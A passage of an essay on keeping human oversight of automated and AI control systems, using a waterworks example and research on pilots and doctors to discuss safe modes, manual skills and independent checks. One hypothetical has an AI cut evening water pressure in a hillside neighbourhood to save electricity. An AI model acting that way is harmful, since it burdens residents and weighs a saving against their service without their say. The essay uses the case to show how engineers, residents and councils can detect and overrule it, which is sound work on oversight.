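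Better interfaces can prevent some errors, such as those made with the touch screen on the McCain. Bainbridge endorses a proposal to show the most important readings on directly wired displays and leave the details to software, so that the operator doesn't depend on screens that may go blank in an emergency. Designers can also ask an overseer to record her own decision before she sees the AI's, so that it doesn't influence hers. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, because explanations can be wrong and people rarely study them closely. A clear display can give a competent operator more time, but she still needs to know the plant.

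### Running, stopping and judging

Overseeing a system can mean running it, switching it to a safe mode or judging whether it serves its purpose. These jobs need different abilities, which people are unlikely to retain equally well.

Switching to a safe mode should be the easiest skill to keep. It takes few actions, the crew can practise them until they are automatic, and the same response can work for many different faults. Knowing when to switch is harder, as the pilots with the faulty altimeter discovered. Bainbridge recommends making the shutdown automatic wherever stopping is simple and cheap. At a waterworks, this would mean a simple controller that takes over at fixed water levels whenever the AI stops responding or exceeds its limits. An operator would still need a clearly labelled switch for the cases the controller missed.

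People can probably keep the ability to run a slow system with modest requirements if they practise often, but they are much less likely to stay able to run a complicated network as well as the AI does. The pilots could still fly, but many lost their place in the procedure, so a water crew should have written steps, a current map of the valves and time to work out the state of the plant. If a storage tank or a safe mode keeps the water flowing for several hours, the operator doesn't have to take over in the confusing first minutes, and more experienced colleagues have time to reach her.

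People can judge whether the system serves its purpose by looking at its results over weeks or months, even though they can't check every decision of an AI that considers more information than a person can. Suppose an AI saves electricity by letting the water pressure drop every evening in one hillside neighbourhood. An engineer can see the drop in independent pressure readings, residents can complain about it, and the town council can decide that the saving isn't worth it. None of them needs fast reactions or has to predict what the AI will do next.

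The research on doctors and pilots doesn't test this kind of judgement, so the case for it rests on reasoning. That judgement depends on measurements the AI doesn't control and on somebody who still understands the water network well enough to know what better service would look like. A utility could lose that knowledge as easily as it loses the skill of turning valves, and a yearly drill might not reveal the loss. As a safeguard, engineers could occasionally plan a week's pumping without the AI, compare their plan with the AI's, and explain the differences to the regulator.
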